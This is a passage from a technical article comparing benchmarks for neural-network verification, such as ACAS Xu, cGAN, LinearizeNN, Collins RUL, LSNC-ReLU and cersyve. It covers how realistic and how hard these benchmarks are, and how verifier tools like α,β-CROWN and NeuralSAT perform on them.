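Realism matters more when comparing verifiers, and ReluSplitter's results give some reason to doubt that its rewritten benchmarks are suitable for this. On the rewritten digit networks, NeuralSAT solved all 41 instances and α,β-CROWN timed out on three. On one of the photograph benchmarks, α,β-CROWN did better, solving many rewritten instances on which NeuralSAT timed out. Adding unstable neurons therefore doesn't produce a general ranking, because the ranking still depends on the original networks.

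Developers could also undo the rewriting. The two neurons that ReluSplitter inserts have weights that are exact multiples of each other, so a program could search for such pairs and merge each into one neuron before verification. This would raise the verifier's score without improving its performance on ordinary trained networks, which are unlikely to contain such pairs. The logic puzzles have a similar weakness. A standard logic solver can easily handle puzzles of this size, and they are hard for a verifier mainly because the encoding hides their structure.

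Engineers who want proofs also tend to make their networks easier to verify. Li and Nguyen cite several methods that do this by training networks to have more stable neurons. A benchmark deliberately filled with unstable neurons may therefore look less and less like the networks that anyone wants to verify.

Kaulen's measurements are the best evidence here that hard problems also arise without any tricks. His networks were trained to be provable, yet verification still can't determine which is more robust. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN proved that the standard network classifies 66.0 percent of the test images correctly and robustly, and timed out on another 6.6 percent. For a wider version, it proved 60.3 percent and timed out on 14.3 percent. The true figure could be as high as 72.6 percent for the standard network and 74.6 percent for the wider one, so the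 wider network may be more or less robust, and only a stronger verifier can determine which.

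## Do benchmarks drawn from applications avoid the same weakness?

If the weakness is the small number of inputs, most benchmarks drawn from applications share it. The table compares ACAS Xu with five benchmarks that come from engineering problems. The largest cGAN network has about 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its properties also vary just five inputs. Some of these benchmarks, including the one with the smallest network, are still much harder than ACAS Xu for most verifiers.

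| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Instances | Average time limit | Solved by best tool | Tools that solved at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | up to 5 | 186 | 2 minutes | 100% | 9 |
| cGAN (road images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 minutes | 95.2% | 2 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 15 minutes | 100% | 9 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 2 to 16 in robustness properties | 62 | 6 minutes | 100% | 7 |
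| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 27 seconds | 100% | 2 |
| cersyve (control safety) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 1.5 minutes | 100% | 3 |

The figures come from Ladner and colleagues. Their statistics and score tables list all six benchmarks in the main track, but their overview table lists LSNC-ReLU in the other track.

Crude methods did much worse on the five newer benchmarks than on ACAS Xu. Agate, the simple input splitter, entered all five and proved none of their more than 180 true properties, though it proved 85 on ACAS Xu. Missing features may explain some of these failures, but network size can't explain them all, since one of the networks has only 275 parameters.

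### Putting an image generator before the controller

LinearizeNN's taxiing controller normally steers by pictures from a camera on the aircraft's wing, but in the benchmark an image generator supplies them. Each picture, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, has 128 values, and nobody can write down the ranges of pixel values that look like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, avoided this problem by training a generator to draw such pictures. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who developed Reluplex.)

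The method has three steps:

1. Collect pictures for which the aircraft's position and heading are known. The study used 10,000 from a flight simulator.
2. Train a generator G that takes the distance p from the centreline, the heading error θ and two further numbers, z₁ and z₂, and draws a picture. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell drawn pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to fool it.
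3. Discard the discriminator and feed the generator's pictures into the controller C.

The numbers z₁ and z₂ are called latent variables. They allow the generator to draw different pictures of the same position, for example with the dashes of the centreline more or less visible. The verifier then analyses the combined network

C(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂)),

which has four inputs, even though 128 pixel values pass through the middle of it.

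Using a generator makes the variation in the images more realistic. Local robustness lets every pixel change a little, which covers camera noise but not a change of lighting or a skid mark. A generator can change many pixels together, as lighting or a skid mark would.

The generator also makes it possible to prove properties of the aircraft's movement. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into small cells and used a verifier to find the range of steering commands in each. They then used the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds. Dividing the space of pixel values instead would create far too many cells.

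### What the generator has to get right

A proof about generated pictures can miss a failure on real ones. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the generator draws (s, 1 − s) for a position s between 0 and 1. The controller computes

ReLU(first pixel + second pixel − 1),

and the property is that this equals 0. The property holds for every generated picture, because the two pixels always add up to 1. But a photograph taken in brighter light might have pixels of 0.6 and 0.6, and the controller would then return 0.2. If the generator had a latent variable that brightened both pixels by up to 0.1, it could draw this photograph, and a verifier would find the violation.

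Even a good generator will almost never reproduce a real photograph exactly, because four inputs can cover at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space of pictures. For each training picture, Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore search for the closest picture of the same position that the generator can produce, then look at how the distances between the two are distributed.

Small distances are reassuring, but the controller could still react strongly to a small difference. Letting each pixel also vary by that distance would cover the difference, but the combined network would then have 132 varying inputs, and much of the original difficulty would return. The distances also depend on the training pictures, which all come from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, so they don't show how well the generator would cover another runway.

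A bad generator can make verification easier. One of the simplified generators in the study showed signs of mode collapse, where a generator draws much the same picture for different inputs. A proof that used this generator would be valid but cover few distinct pictures. Another simplified generator, trained to copy a larger one, matched the real pictures closely.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that there is no established way to model the range of real images a system might meet. LinearizeNN comes from their work, in which they approximate the taxiing network with linear formulas, each for its own region of inputs. For each region, the verifier has to show that the network's output stays within a margin of the formula:

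A·x + b + lower margin ≤ network(x) ≤ A·x + b + upper margin.

A proof shows that the formula is accurate, but showing that the aircraft stays on the runway requires further analysis. The benchmark also limits each latent variable to between −0.8 and 0.8, whereas the original generator was trained on values between −1 and 1, so the proofs cover at most 64 percent of the combinations of latent values used in training.

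### Checking a generator against its discriminator

The cGAN benchmark applies the same technique to driving, but without a controller. A generator takes a requested distance to the vehicle ahead and four noise values, and produces a 32- or 64-pixel-wide image of the road. The discriminator uses this image to estimate the distance. The property allows each input to vary over a small range and requires the estimate to stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

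The eight cGAN networks include convolutional networks and vision transformers, neither of which appears in ACAS Xu. cGAN also separates tools that did well on ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each proved eight cGAN properties, and NeuralSAT proved four. CORA, NNV and nnenum proved none, although each had proved at least 130 of the 139 true properties on ACAS Xu.

Part of this gap may exist because NNV doesn't yet handle attention. cGAN also has only 21 instances, too few to measure small differences between tools.

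The benchmark's proposers want to test generators, and the property is reasonable for that purpose. It provides less assurance about driving, because the generator and the discriminator learned together and could share a mistake. If the generator drew every vehicle too small and the discriminator learned to allow for this, the two distances would agree, but the estimate could be wrong for a real photograph. The discriminator also sees real pictures during training, which makes a shared mistake less likely, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

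### An industrial benchmark with hundreds of inputs

The Collins RUL benchmark comes from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment. Its three convolutional networks use 400 to 800 sensor readings, taken over time, to predict a part's remaining useful life (RUL). Airlines can use these predictions to replace parts as needed instead of on a fixed schedule.

The benchmark has three kinds of property. Robustness properties limit how much the estimate can change when some readings change by 5 to 40 percent. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift in one direction by 5 to 20 percent. "If-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges. These properties are more varied than those in the usual image benchmark, and their meaning is clear to an engineer.

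However, the robustness properties change only 2 to 16 readings at a time, which models a few isolated faulty readings. A drifting sensor would distort all its readings in the series, and vibration could affect several sensors at once.

Although Collins RUL is saturated, it can still reveal a tool's weaknesses. CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 violations. SobolBox, which samples the network, found every violation but correctly reported only one of the true properties.

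### The smallest network is one of the hardest

LSNC-ReLU has about a fiftieth as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of it. The next best, NNV and PyRAT, found nine and eight of the 12 violations but proved none of the 68 true properties.

The benchmark concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its state x consists of six numbers: two coordinates, the tilt, and the rate at which each of these changes. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. It is zero when the drone hovers at its target and positive elsewhere, rather like the height of a ball in a bowl. If V keeps falling, the drone approaches the target. Writing F(x) for the state one step later, the property is roughly

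V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x with c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

The lower limit c₁ excludes the target itself, where V is already zero and can't fall further.

The inequality is hard to verify, probably in part because its two sides are almost equal. The drone moves only slightly in one step, so V falls only slightly, and a small error in the bounds can keep the verifier from proving that it falls. Suppose all state values are positive, V is their sum, and each step shrinks every value by 10 percent. If V ranges from 0.9 to 1.02 over some box, plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.918 on its next value. That is more than 0.9, the lowest current value, so the verifier can't prove that V falls.

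Each box must be small enough that V varies by less than about 11 percent over it. Covering the region where V lies between 0.5 and 1 takes at least 122 such boxes with two state values, and more than 33 million with six. Symbolic bounds would solve this example immediately, but in the benchmark, ReLU neurons in the controller and in the model of the drone's motion make these bounds less exact.

The ring shape adds work for a verifier that uses boxes, because it has to process the many small boxes that cross the ring's edges.

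The scores may overstate how hard the benchmark is. Only five of the 13 tools appear in the results. Eight entered this benchmark, according to the developers' own lists, so the other three probably timed out on every instance. The time limit was also about a quarter of the limit for ACAS Xu, and some tools might have proved more with more time.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and had already worked on this type of problem. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the team said a new technique for discarding solved parts of a subproblem cut the running time of Lyapunov proofs by more than half. But Vibecheck, from another university, also solved every instance, so a tool from outside the team can do well on the benchmark.

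LSNC-ReLU is also less realistic than it sounds. To avoid trigonometric functions, it represents the drone's motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it. A proof applies only to this imitation. To extend the proof to a real drone, one would have to show that V falls by more than the imitation's error could add to V.

### Proving safety over the whole state space

According to the cersyve proposal, most benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, cover either small changes around data samples or only part of the state space. This criticism is fair for most of ACAS Xu's properties, but property 7 covers the entire input space. The cersyve benchmark covers every state within the limits of each control task.

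Its networks are safety certificates, which label each state as safe or not. Suppose φ(x) ≤ 0 means that state x is labelled safe. A verifier must then prove two things about every state:

- **Constraint satisfaction:** if φ(x) ≤ 0, then x really does meet the safety requirement, such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle.
- **Forward invariance:** if φ(x) ≤ 0, then φ(F(x)) ≤ 0, so the next state is labelled safe too.

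If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe at every later step. The standard ACAS Xu properties only concern the network's advice at a single moment. Each network in the benchmark includes both the controller and the system's motion so that the two conditions can be expressed.

Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 cersyve instances, while PyRAT and CORA each missed one. NNV proved only one of the six true properties and nnenum proved none, so cersyve separates them from the leading tools better than ACAS Xu does. But with 12 instances, a single timeout lowers a tool's score by more than 8 percentage points. Each task has two certificates, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Half the properties hold and half fail, so the fine-tuning probably repaired the certificate in each pair.

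### Why size and inputs are poor guides to difficulty

PyRAT did as well as any verifier at proving cGAN properties but proved nothing on LSNC-ReLU, the drone benchmark. The two benchmarks have almost the same number of inputs, and even the smallest cGAN network has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the drone network. The cGAN time limit was almost 40 times as long, which may explain part of the difference. The properties also differ. The cGAN property covers small input ranges and leaves some slack, while the drone property covers a whole ring of inputs with little slack.

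An older experiment shows that more inputs need not make a problem harder either. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, tested MIPVerify, a tool that turns a network into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. MIPVerify had up to two hours per problem to find the largest possible value of an output, or of the difference between two outputs.

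Some of the questions concerned small taxiing networks that took all 128 pixels as input directly, without a generator. MIPVerify answered all 180 of these, in less than 20 seconds on average, but only 90 of the 180 ACAS Xu questions. The taxiing networks had 32 to 128 ReLU neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Each pixel could change by at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ACAS Xu questions used the much wider input regions of properties 1 to 4. Strong and colleagues' own optimiser, a modified version of Marabou, also answered more of the taxiing questions (126) than of the ACAS Xu ones (97).

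### Which faults remain?

Each of the five benchmarks fixes something that critics dislike about ACAS Xu, but none of them fixes everything:

| Benchmark | Faults it repairs | Faults it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Small, simple networks; ties between strong tools | Five inputs |
| LinearizeNN | No camera images | Four inputs; saturated |
| Collins RUL | Only fully connected networks | Few inputs vary at once; saturated |
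| LSNC-ReLU | Most tools near the maximum; advice at a single moment only | Six inputs; tiny ReLU network |
| cersyve | Properties that cover part of the state space; advice at a single moment only | Two to six inputs; small ReLU networks |

A benchmark drawn from an application can have many varying inputs. In the competition's power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, networks use the demand for power to predict how to run a grid, and Ladner and colleagues list 22 to 402 inputs. The networks also contain sigmoid and trigonometric functions. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances and Vibecheck 66, but NeuralSAT, in third place, solved 48. The benchmark's proposers acknowledge that their changes to the demand don't exactly match physical laws, so the inputs are not fully realistic.
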